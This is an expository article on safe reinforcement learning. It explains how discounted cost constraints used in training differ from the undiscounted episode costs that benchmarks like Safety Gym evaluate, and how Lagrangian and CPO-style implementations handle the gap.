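# Discounted training costs and undiscounted evaluation in deep safe reinforcement learning

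## The two ways of adding up safety cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

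Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a second signal, the cost, which registers unsafe events, and limits how much cost the policy may accumulate. The field adds up the costs from each step in two ways. Most algorithm papers place the limit on a discounted sum, in which a cost counts for less the later it comes. Most benchmarks score the finished policy with the plain sum, under which a limit of 25 means something quite different.

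### The constrained problem

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks built at OpenAI. In one task, a robot drives to a series of goal positions and earns reward for approaching and reaching them. Hazard zones, marked as circles, are scattered across the floor, and the robot can drive through them. By default, the cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard zone, and 0 on every other step. The shortest path to a goal often crosses a hazard zone, so reward and safety conflict.

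A cost limit lets the designer state the tolerable amount of cost directly. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward and do without a separate cost signal, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

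The standard formal model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each move. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return (the sum of its rewards) among those that keep each expected cost at or below its limit.

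"Expected" means averaged over all the randomness in the floor layout, the robot's starting position and the policy itself. The limit therefore applies to the average cost across episodes, and a single episode can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25.

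There remains the question of what "cost" adds up to. Take an episode of 1,000 steps and write c_t for the cost at step t, counting from 0. The plain sum is

episode cost = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_999

and the discounted sum is

discounted cost = c_0 + γ_c · c_1 + γ_c² · c_2 + … + γ_c^999 · c_999

where γ_c, the cost discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.99. Many papers let the discounted sum run on for ever. At 0.99 this hardly matters, since all the steps after the thousandth together could add no more than about 0.004.

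A limit of 25 on episode cost means that, on average, the robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazard zones, regardless of when those steps occur. A limit of 25 on discounted cost bounds a weighted count, in which a violation on the first step weighs 1, a violation at step 100 weighs about 0.37, and one near the end of the episode weighs almost nothing. The number of violations this limit allows therefore depends on when they happen.

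The constrained framework does not specify how to add up cost. Ray and colleagues note that the return in reinforcement learning is usually a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, an undiscounted sum over a finite one, or a long-run average per step, and that the cost can take any of these forms. The choice often matters little for reward, because researchers mostly want to know which policy is better, and a policy that scores well on the discounted sum tends to score well on the undiscounted one too. It matters more for a cost limit, which is an absolute number whose meaning depends on how the cost is added up.

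### Why learning algorithms discount

If people care about the undiscounted sum of costs, using the discounted sum needs a justification, which comes mostly from the mathematics of learning.

A learning agent has to predict the future cost of its actions, and it does so with a recursive rule, the Bellman equation. The future cost from here equals the cost of this step plus γ_c times the future cost from the next state. The algorithm starts with a poor guess and applies the rule over and over, each time replacing the old prediction with the right-hand side. Suppose two sets of predictions differ by at most 10 in any state. After one update at γ_c = 0.99 they differ by at most 9.9, after a hundred by at most 3.7, and after about 460 by at most 0.1. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. It forces all starting guesses towards one answer. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement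 Learning* (2026) relies on this property for a different safety quantity, a discounted value for reaching a safe set of states, and finds that its Bellman equation has a unique bounded solution. At a discount factor of 1 the update no longer shrinks the gap by itself, and convergence has to come from somewhere else, such as a fixed number of remaining steps. (The guarantee covers exact updates. A neural network only approximates them, so in deep reinforcement learning the contraction is a help and not a proof.)

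Discounting also keeps the predictions bounded. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted cost from any state is at most 1 + γ_c + γ_c² + … = 1/(1 − γ_c), which is 100 when γ_c = 0.99. Without discounting, a robot that stays in a hazard zone forever has an infinite future cost, which no network can learn to output.

Discounted estimates also vary less. If the robot commits a violation on each step independently with probability 0.025, the episode cost has a standard deviation of about 4.9, while the cost discounted at 0.99 has one of about 1.1. An action that causes one extra violation a few steps later changes either sum by about 1, which is much easier to detect when the standard deviation is 1.1. Real violations come in clusters, so the exact figures will differ, but discounting still reduces the noise because fewer random future steps carry much weight in the estimate.

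Researchers also discount cost for convenience, because reward critics already use discounting and the same machinery can then be reused for cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count the limit on expected discounted cost among the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to this similarity to the reward. If reward and cost share one discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two equals the same weighted sum of their values. Wachi, Shen and Sui nonetheless give cost its own discount factor and note that the survey's key ideas extend to undiscounted problems.

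The quantity 1/(1 − γ_c) is the effective horizon. At γ_c = 0.99 it is 100 steps, a tenth of a 1,000-step episode. The weights fade smoothly, and the first 100 steps hold about 63 per cent of the total weight. Discounting at 0.99 is equivalent to giving the episode a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step. Such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and its expected undiscounted cost equals the discounted cost of the original, endless episode. An algorithm that constrains discounted cost at 0.99 is in effect solving the safety problem for a robot that operates for about 100 steps on average, starting from wherever episodes start.

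### The parts of a safe learner

**The cost critic** is the network that predicts future cost, either from a state (V_c) or from a state and an action (Q_c). Its training target is the cost just received plus γ_c times its own prediction for the next state, so it learns a discounted sum of future costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the widely used CPO algorithm, defines V_c and Q_c in the same way as the value functions for reward, with cost in place of reward.

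The **cost advantage** of an action is Q_c minus V_c (*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the policy's future discounted cost from some state is 3, and cutting through a hazard would bring it to 5, the cut has an advantage of +2, which is bad because it means more cost. Advantages let an algorithm estimate the effect of a policy change before trying it. The discounted cost of a new policy equals that of the old one plus 1/(1 − γ_c) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions, where the average gives more weight to states that come early. CPO approximates this identity to keep each update within the limit, and the more recent *CSPO* (2026) includes the same 1/(1 − γ_c) factor in its constraint. With γ_c = 0.99, an average cost advantage of 0.01 per decision raises the predicted discounted cost by 1.

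**The multiplier**, λ, is the weight on cost in a Lagrangian method. The agent maximises its return minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit d. A second update raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, but never takes it under zero. With a step size of 0.01, a measured cost of 35 against a limit of 25 raises λ by 0.1. Ray and colleagues built two of their baselines this way. The programmer chooses which cost to use in the λ update, and it can differ from the one the critic uses.

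**Time-limit truncation** is the ending of an episode by a step limit rather than by an event in the environment. Gymnasium, a standard open-source interface for reinforcement learning environments, has a wrapper that sends a "truncated" signal when the step limit runs out, distinct from the "terminated" signal that comes from the task itself. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* explains that the training target must still include the prediction for the next state after a truncation, but not after a true termination, when there is no future to predict. Even on the last step, the cost critic therefore predicts violations that will never happen because the episode ends there. Its prediction describes an endless run, while the benchmark counts only the 1,000 steps that happened. OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, lists reward,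 cost and the two ending signals as separate outputs of every step, so an algorithm has the information it needs to handle each ending correctly.

### What the benchmarks add up

Safety Gym set most of the conventions that later work follows. It evaluates policies on the problem of maximising the expected sum of rewards over an episode while keeping the expected sum of costs at or below d. Both sums are undiscounted. The cost at each step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a robot that enters a hazard zone and knocks over a fragile object on the same step incurs a cost of 1, not 2. The limit d is 25 in every constrained experiment, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

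Dividing the cost limit by the episode length gives a cost rate of 0.025, which means the robot may be unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps. Ray and colleagues also compute the cost rate over the whole of training, as the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps taken, to measure how much harm the learning process did. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. When they compare policies at the end of training, they rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, whatever their returns.

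The environments supply a cost at each step but do not enforce any of this. The paper leaves the constraint function to the algorithm and the threshold to the human designer. An algorithm that limits discounted cost is therefore allowed in Safety Gym, but it is evaluated on episode cost, with a limit of 25.

Later benchmarks continued to sum costs without discounting. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides 16 environments on a free physics engine and defines the constraint as the expected undiscounted cost over a finite horizon. A policy's score is that cost divided by the environment's limit, so a score above 1 is a violation. The score applies only to the final policy, run without exploration noise. The baseline algorithms nevertheless used a discount factor of 0.99 in training.

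Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is a more confusing case. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the constraint on discounted cost over an infinite horizon, as CPO does, and lists a cost limit of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99. The costs in its results tables, however, must be undiscounted episode totals. An agent trained without any constraint scores a cost of 943.57 on a task in which a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, and the discounted sum at 0.99 could not exceed 100. The example script in the library's *Basic Usage* also appears to add up cost without discounting, with a loop of 1,000 steps and one running counter each for return and cost. A reader who combines the paper's formula with its tables could easily conclude that the limit of 25 on discounted cost is also the limit on the episode costs in the tables.

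Tetteh and Fleming use eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the same 1,000 steps and the same limit. They are unusually explicit that the implementations train their value functions on discounted targets, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

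## What a discounted limit lets through

Some of the mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted evaluation is only a matter of scale. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that a cost limit must be on the same scale as the cost it bounds. A limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps must therefore be reduced before it can apply to discounted cost. One way to convert it is to assume that violations occur at a steady rate, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does. At 0.025 violations per step and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the limit becomes 2.5.

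Even with the right scale, a policy can satisfy a discounted limit of 2.5, with no estimation error or training failure, and still commit 633 violations in an episode.

### Late violations and early ones

With a cost discount factor of 0.99, the weight of a violation halves about every 69 steps and falls to a tenth about every 229. For an unbroken run of violations that starts at step a and stops just before step b, the weights add up to

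discounted cost = (0.99^a − 0.99^b) / 0.01

A robot that drives safely for 900 steps and then sits in a hazard zone for the last 100 has an episode cost of 100, four times the benchmark limit. Its discounted cost is (0.99^900 − 0.99^1000) / 0.01, or about 0.0075, less than 1/300 of the discounted limit.

The robot could enter the hazard zone much sooner. If it drives in at step 367 and stays until the end, it commits 633 violations and has a discounted cost of 2.497, still within the limit of 2.5. Entering at step 366 would raise the cost to 2.52, which exceeds the limit. No policy that satisfies the limit can average more than about 633 violations per episode, because the cost never exceeds 1 per step and the last steps are discounted most.

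Suppose a robot starts inside a hazard zone, takes three steps to get out, and never violates the constraint again. Its discounted cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, which exceeds the discounted limit of 2.5. Its episode cost is 3, about an eighth of the benchmark's limit.

| When the robot is unsafe | Episode cost | Within 25? | Discounted cost | Within 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, on 2.5 per cent of steps | 25 | yes | 2.50 | yes |
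| The last 100 steps | 100 | no | 0.0075 | yes |
| Step 367 to the end | 633 | no | 2.497 | yes |
| The first 3 steps | 3 | yes | 2.97 | no |

If the designer mistakenly applies the limit of 25 directly to discounted cost without converting it, the robot can be unsafe at every step from 138 onwards, a total of 862 violations.

### How far apart the two sums can be

For an episode of T steps with non-negative costs, the two sums always obey

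γ_c^(T−1) × episode cost ≤ discounted cost ≤ episode cost

The proof starts from the weight γ_c^t, which lies between γ_c^(T−1) and 1 because γ_c is at most 1 and t runs from 0 to T − 1. Multiplying all three quantities by c_t keeps them in order because c_t is not negative. Summing over steps gives the inequality, and averaging over episodes preserves it. The discounted cost equals the episode cost when every violation happens at step 0, and γ_c^(T−1) times the episode cost when every violation happens at the last step.

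The right-hand half means that discounting can only make a policy look safer than it is. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) makes a similar point about the probability that an episode ends in an error state. The paper's discounted version of this risk never exceeds the true probability, and it gives more weight to errors in the near future. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error that is certain to happen at step 300 has a true risk of 1 and a discounted risk of about 0.05.

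The left-hand half is the useful one for safety, because it caps the episode cost at the discounted cost divided by γ_c^(T−1). With γ_c = 0.99 and T = 1,000, that divisor is about 0.000044. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) gives nearly the same figure for reward, where a reward of 1 a thousand steps ahead shrinks to about 0.00004. A discounted cost of 2.5 therefore guarantees only that the episode has at most about 57,000 violations, which is no constraint on an episode of 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing an episode cost of at most 25 this way would require a discounted limit of about 0.0011. A policy that committed one violation in every episode, at any step up to 678, would exceed that limit.

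### How training turns the gap into behaviour

The discounted limit can allow unsafe behaviour late in the episode, but this arithmetic doesn't prove that a trained robot will behave that way. That depends on the policy the optimiser finds.

Suppose the robot must cross 600 steps of clear floor before it can reach any hazard. Even if it then spends all 400 remaining steps in hazard zones, its discounted cost is (0.99^600 − 0.99^1000) / 0.01, or about 0.24. Every policy therefore satisfies the limit of 2.5, including one that ignores safety, so the constraint is slack and does not affect which policy is best.

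In a Lagrangian method, the slack drives the multiplier λ to zero. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), λ rises until the policy meets the constraint, which here it does from the start. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) show in *Sauté RL* that the best λ is then zero, because any positive λ would reward the agent for the slack. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 1, λ falls by at least 0.0226 at each update and reaches zero within 45 updates.

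From then on the agent maximises reward alone. If the fastest route runs through the hazard zones, the agent takes it, and up to 400 violations per episode go unpenalised. Someone monitoring only the discounted cost during training would see the constraint satisfied by a factor of ten. Many implementations instead update the multiplier from the measured episode cost, and in this task their λ would rise. An algorithm without a multiplier has the same problem if it checks each update against a discounted limit, as CPO does in its published form, because no update in this task can fail that check.

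The gap also matters when hazards are within reach from the start. Suppose a shortcut takes the robot through 30 consecutive steps of hazard. Measured from its first step, the shortcut has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.99^30) / 0.01, or about 26. If the robot takes it at step t, it adds about 26 × 0.99^t to the episode's discounted cost. That is ten times the discounted limit at step 0, but by step 234 it has fallen to 2.48, which is within the limit. The undiscounted episode cost is 30 in both cases, above the benchmark limit of 25.

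The same effect appears in Sootla and colleagues' method, which includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state so that the agent can take more care as the budget runs down. The budget starts at the limit. At each step the method subtracts that step's cost and divides the remainder by the safety discount factor, which keeps the update rule the same at every step. The budget therefore grows by about 1 per cent on each step without a violation. Starting from 2.5, an untouched budget reaches 26.3 by step 234, enough for the 30-step shortcut, and passes 100 by step 368. A robot with a budget of 100 that commits a violation has (100 − 1) / 0.99 = 100 left, so it can be unsafe on every remaining step without running out. With a discount factor below 1, the method would permit this even though it is meant to keep every episode within budget, a much stricter aim than limiting the average.

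Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, describe the general pattern as "prioritizing short-term constraint satisfaction over episodic goals". They say this can cause algorithms built for the infinite-horizon discounted problem to fail the constraints of fixed-length tasks. They make this claim in their introduction, based on earlier work. If they are right, many methods are at risk, since Agnihotri (2025) writes in the doctoral dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that most existing constrained methods are specialised for the discounted setting.

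### The objection that reward is discounted too

A defender of discounting can reply that these examples leave out the fact that the algorithm also discounts reward. When a violation comes late, both the violation and the reward that the robot gains by committing it count for little.

This is correct for a fixed multiplier and equal discount factors. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that maximising the Lagrangian is then ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki had reached the same result for error states, where weighting the discounted risk is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters one. Suppose the 30-step shortcut adds 13 in reward, discounted from its first step. At step 0 the agent compares 13 with a penalty of 26λ. At step 500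 both are about 150 times smaller, so the result is the same. A unit of cost offsets λ units of reward at every step, and the shortcut is worth taking whenever λ is below about 0.5.

The agent therefore gains nothing by deliberately postponing its violations. In support of this, Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem that, with equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that its choices depend on the state and not on the time step. The robot that behaves perfectly for 367 steps and then parks in a hazard zone is a worst case that training has no particular tendency to produce. Late violations are a danger where hazards lie late in the episode, as in the task with 600 steps of clear floor.

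But the algorithm adjusts λ until the discounted cost meets the limit, and that cost depends almost entirely on the first few hundred steps. Early behaviour therefore determines how heavily cost is weighted against reward for the whole episode.

In this example, a robot faces hazards in the first 100 steps and again from step 600 on. Without any penalty, it is unsafe on 5 per cent of the first 100 steps and on all of the last 400. The early violations contribute 3.17 to the discounted cost and the late ones 0.24. The total of 3.41 exceeds the limit of 2.5, so λ rises. Even removing all 400 late violations would leave the cost above the limit, but it is enough to cut the early ones from 5 per episode to about 3.6. If the λ that achieves this small cut is too low to outweigh the reward from the late violations, they all remain. The finished policy then meets its discounted limit with an undiscounted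 episode cost of about 404. If the early hazards are instead hard to avoid, λ climbs high and the robot becomes needlessly cautious for the rest of the episode.

This diagnosis suggests using undiscounted risk to choose the weight between reward and risk, while still letting the agent learn with discounted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, where the agent's moves did not go as intended 21 per cent of the time. The combination found the same policy as learning with undiscounted risk throughout. The result fits the view that most of the harm comes from the weight, but it is weak evidence about 1,000-step episodes, because an error state is never far away in so small a grid.

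The equal-discounting reply also does not cover harm that comes long after the reward, because the exchange rate stays constant only for reward and cost that arrive at the same time. Suppose a corridor gives the robot a reward of 1 on entry and leads unavoidably to 20 violations that begin 300 steps later. At the entrance, the discounted cost of those violations is 0.89. With λ at 1 the robot enters, although the undiscounted cost is 20. This is why *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which proposes an agent that keeps a separate estimate of its future violations, advises a discount factor of 1 for that estimate whenever the number of steps is finite, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their weight.

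Discounting can mislead even an agent that only minimises cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, and then the costs stop. Moving away from the goal costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for going to the goal and 10 for moving away forever, so the agent never goes to the goal. With a factor of 0.95, the discounted costs are 13.1 and 20, so the agent goes to the goal.

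The safety version of this problem concerns a robot in a state from which it cannot avoid violating its safety constraints. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) propose that such a robot should minimise its discounted violations. They prove that, in deterministic environments without a time limit, it will then return to a state from which it can stay safe, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. The required factor depends on the environment, and is higher when the way back is long and involves large violations.

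The natural response is to discount cost less than reward, or not at all, but then the exchange rate between them is no longer constant. If reward keeps a factor of 0.99 and cost gets a factor of 1, a violation at step 500 weighs about 150 times as much against reward as one at step 0. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of problems that combine several discount factors, warn that this apparently small change leads to quite different optimal policies. In general, the best policy then depends on the time step. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for computing such policies, but, as Geibel and Wysotzki note, it requires both factors to be below 1 and a finite set of states. In *SaFormer* (2023), a study of deep reinforcement learning from recorded data on a simulated running robot, two baseline algorithms became extremely unstable with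 a cost discount factor of 1 and produced policies that broke the limit.

### When the gap is harmless

If the cost profile (the expected cost at each step of the episode) is level, the discounted and undiscounted sums are proportional, so a converted limit on the discounted sum enforces the intended limit on the undiscounted sum. Some benchmark tasks should come close to this. In Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, a robot that accelerates quickly and then holds its speed violates the speed limit at a roughly constant rate.

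A discounted limit of 2.5 corresponds to an episode cost of 25 if the robot is unsafe at a constant rate from the first step. Suppose instead that it starts on clear floor, commits no violations in its first 50 steps, and is then unsafe at a constant rate. Those 50 steps are only 5 per cent of the episode, but they hold about 40 per cent of the discounted weight. A policy that just meets the limit can then be unsafe on 4.1 per cent of the remaining steps, which gives an episode cost of 39 instead of the 25 the designer wanted.

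Short episodes also keep the gap small. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, introduce Circle2D, a test task with episodes of at most 50 steps, a cost limit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last step of such an episode still has a weight of 0.61, so a discounted limit of 5 allows fewer than 8 violations even if they all come at the end. The paper uses the symbol J_C for both expected discounted cost and the average undiscounted sum. This matters little in Circle2D but could matter much more in the paper's Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which are much longer. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) relies on similar conditions. Its discounted constraint is a conservative stand-in for a limit on the probability of any violation when the discount factor is high enough and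 the horizon short enough, although part of the argument is heuristic.

Hazards that occur only at the start of the episode pose no safety problem either. If the robot can be unsafe only in its first 30 steps, every violation has a weight of at least 0.75, so the episode cost is at most a third higher than the discounted cost. But a discounted limit of 2.5, calculated for violations spread over the whole episode, is too strict here. It allows at most 3.3 violations where the benchmark would accept 25, so the robot gives up reward to be safer than the benchmark requires.

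Finally, the two measures agree when the limit is zero. Ganai and colleagues prove that the discounted cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy never commits a violation from there. The inequality between the two sums also implies that, in a single episode, if one sum is zero, so is the other. In practice, though, a violation on the last of 1,000 steps adds only 0.00004 to the discounted cost, which a neural network that predicts cost is unlikely to distinguish from zero.

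## Finding out which cost an algorithm actually constrains

The examples so far have assumed that an algorithm enforces the limit on expected discounted cost stated in its formula, but the software researchers run often does something else. A paper may define the constraint on discounted cost while a public implementation of the same algorithm compares the undiscounted episode cost with the limit, in which case late violations count after all. To know which cost a program constrains, a reader has to check four details of the method, and the code is usually the best place to find them.

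### Four places to look

The cost critic's training target, or the advantage formula if the method uses cost advantages, shows how much a later violation counts against an action. At a cost discount factor of 0.99, a violation 300 steps after the action that caused it keeps 0.99^300 of its weight, or about 5 per cent. A violation one step after the action keeps 99 per cent, whether it happens at step 3 or step 950, because the discount depends on the delay between action and violation. The same factor may also apply to reward. The CPO agent in FSRL, an open-source library of safe learning algorithms, has a single discount factor for both, 0.99 by default, so a user who raises it for safety also changes the reward problem.

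On-policy algorithms, which learn only from episodes produced by the current policy, often shorten this reach further. They compute advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's prediction errors over the steps after an action and shrinks each error according to its distance. The shrinkage per step is γ_c times a second parameter, which is 0.95 in both FSRL and the *Lagrangian Methods* page of SafePO's documentation, so the product is about 0.94. Suppose an action leads to a violation 100 steps later. If the critic predicts the violation immediately after the action, 37 per cent of the violation's cost is attributed to the action. If the critic doesn't predict the violation until it happens, only 0.2 per cent is. Early in training a cost critic predicts very little, so the policy learns almost nothing about distant harm.

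The cost estimate that the algorithm compares with the limit determines whether late violations can trigger any correction. A Lagrangian method makes this comparison in the multiplier update, and CPO makes it in the constraint offset, which is the current cost minus the limit. Before averaging over the episodes in the batch, a violation at step 950 adds 1 to the undiscounted episode cost but only 0.99^950, about 0.00007, to the discounted cost from the start of the episode. Some methods instead use the cost critic's average prediction over a batch of states.

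The measured cost also depends on how the policy chooses its actions. During training, the policy samples them at random, but Tetteh and Fleming evaluate their final policies with the deterministic mean action, and FSRL also evaluates deterministically by default. A policy can therefore have a mean episode cost of 25 in training and a different one in evaluation, even though both sums are undiscounted.

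In theory, the policy update weights step t by γ^t, so the policy hardly learns from what it does late in the episode. Most code omits this factor, and the omission is easy to miss. If the code takes the mean over all the steps in the batch, a state at step 950 has the same weight in the update as a state at step 0.

Finally, when the clock ends an episode, the code either includes the critic's prediction in the last training target, as Gymnasium recommends, or leaves it out. Consider a robot that drives into a hazard zone at step 950 and stays there. With the prediction, its discounted cost from that step is 100, the cost of staying forever. Without it, the cost is (1 − 0.99^50) / 0.01, or about 39.5. Treating the time limit as a real ending thus lowers the discounted cost of violations near the end. The difference shrinks quickly for earlier violations and is less than 1 for a robot that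 enters the zone at step 500.

When the task ends an episode early, the episode can also meet a cost limit meant for a longer one. If a walking robot breaks the speed limit on a quarter of its steps and falls at step 100, its episode cost is 25. This is within the cost limit, but the cost rate is ten times what the designer intended.

### The factor that practical code leaves out

The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to raise its discounted return:

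gradient = expected sum over t of γ^t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · Q(s_t, a_t)

The middle term is the parameter change that would make the action a_t more likely in the state s_t, and Q is the discounted value of taking that action. The formula discounts twice, since Q discounts an action's consequences by their distance from the action, and γ^t discounts each step's whole contribution by its distance from the start of the episode.

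*A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) says that most modern policy gradient methods ignore the outer factor to improve stability and reduce variance. It cites the papers that introduced PPO, TD3 and SAC, three of the most widely used algorithms. Including the factor would also make more than half of the data in a 1,000-step episode nearly useless for training, because everything after step 460 would have less than 1 per cent of the influence of the first step.

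*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the simplified update for the gradient of the discounted objective. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) prove that the update's expected value need not be the gradient of any function. They also show that on some tasks the exact expected updates push the policy towards the worst possible outcome.

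More recently, *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) showed that the simplified update still converges to the best discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state. The weight on a state then affects only how fast the policy learns there. In a neural network all states share parameters, so an improvement in one state can make another worse, and the weights determine which state is favored. For general policies like these, the paper proves only that the updates get close to a point where the true gradient is zero, with an error bound that shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The results cover a single objective, so they apply to a Lagrangian method only while λ is fixed and reward minus λ times cost can be treated as a single reward.

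Omitting the discount weight mostly helps safety. In the task where the robot crosses clear floor for 600 steps before the first hazard, the theoretically correct update would give its behaviour at that hazard a weight of 0.0024, while the simplified update gives it a weight of 1. The multiplier still has to be positive for the algorithm to penalise cost, but any penalty then applies in full to the late steps.

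Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, offer two ways to interpret a discounted critic combined with an undiscounted weighting of states. In the first, the true objective is the undiscounted sum, so the states need no γ^t weighting, and the critic's discount is a compromise that makes the critic easier to learn. In the second, the true objective is the discounted sum, and leaving out γ^t acts like an auxiliary training task. The first interpretation suits a safety benchmark, where the limit applies to the undiscounted sum. The critic's discount then biases the estimates, and a designer can reduce this bias by raising γ_c, though this adds noise.

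### What a discounted critic averages to

If late states count as much as early ones, the average of a discounted cost critic over all visited states turns out to be an undiscounted quantity. The simplest case is a robot that runs forever and has settled into a stationary state distribution, meaning that the proportion of time it spends in each state no longer changes. For every state, the Bellman equation gives

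V_c(state) = expected cost now + γ_c · expected V_c(next state)

Now average both sides over the stationary distribution. The average of the expected cost is the cost rate. Because the distribution does not change from one step to the next, the next states have the same distribution as the current ones, so the average of V_c is the same number on both sides. Call it A. Then

A = cost rate + γ_c · A

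and therefore A = cost rate / (1 − γ_c). At a cost rate of 0.025 and a factor of 0.99, A is 2.5.

The discount factor changes only the scale of the average critic value over a policy's own stationary states. The timing of a violation no longer matters, because every violation comes soon after the states just before it. A limit on this average is therefore a limit on the policy's cost rate, while a limit on the critic's value at the start of an episode is a limit on discounted cost. Two algorithms with identical critics and limits can therefore constrain different things.

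The identity also shows what the average cost advantage in practical code measures. The advantage of an action is its cost plus γ_c times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Averaged over the states that a new policy visits, this equals the new cost rate minus (1 − γ_c) times the average old value. If the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one, the second term is roughly the old cost rate, so the average cost advantage is approximately the change in cost rate. In episodes of 1,000 steps, multiplying it by 1,000 gives the approximate change in episode cost.

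### On-policy Lagrangian methods

An on-policy Lagrangian method of the kind in SafePO repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the mean episode cost.
2. Change the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (mean episode cost − 25)).
3. Change the policy to raise the batch average of (A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ), where A_r is the reward advantage and A_c the cost advantage.

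The cost advantages use γ_c = 0.99, but the update of the multiplier λ uses no discounting. SafePO updates λ every epoch from the total cost of the current episodes, with a limit of 25. OmniSafe (2023) minimises −λ × (mean episode cost − limit), which likewise raises λ when the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. FSRL updates λ from a training statistic named "cost", which its Lagrangian class does not discount.

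The libraries update λ differently. SafePO uses Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the documentation's example, λ starts at 0.001, the learning rate is 0.035 and the measured episode cost is 50. Adam's first step is the size of the learning rate regardless of the gap between the cost and its limit, so λ rises to about 0.036, as it would for a cost of 26. FSRL uses a PID controller, which sets λ from the current gap, the accumulated gap and the change in the gap, with default coefficients of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1.

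In all of these versions, λ can settle only if the mean episode cost equals the limit, or if it is below the limit and λ is zero. The method therefore holds the mean undiscounted episode cost at 25, even though its critic is discounted. In the task where every hazard lies beyond step 600, the robot's 400 late violations count in full in the update of λ, so λ rises. The penalty reaches the late steps because the policy update has no γ^t factor. Combining discounted advantages with an undiscounted multiplier removes most of the danger of a purely discounted constraint.

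The remaining problem is short credit, meaning that the critic neglects harm that occurs long after the action that caused it. Suppose a robot commits 40 violations per episode. Twenty come from the corridor in the earlier example, which gives a reward of 1 at the entrance and causes the violations 300 steps later. The other 20 come from cutting corners, where each corner cut gains 0.5 in reward and immediately causes one violation. The sensible way to reduce violations from 40 to at most 25 is to avoid the corridor, which loses a reward of only 1.

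The training algorithm makes a worse choice. The robot stops cutting corners once λ exceeds 0.5, but it avoids the corridor, whose discounted cost is 0.89, only once λ exceeds 1/0.89, or about 1.12. As λ rises from zero, the robot therefore gives up corners first. When only five are left, the episode cost is 25 and λ stops rising. The final policy still uses the corridor and loses 7.5 in reward, when it could have lost 1. Short credit makes the robot use its cost budget badly, but the policy still meets the limit because the multiplier is updated from the measured episode cost.

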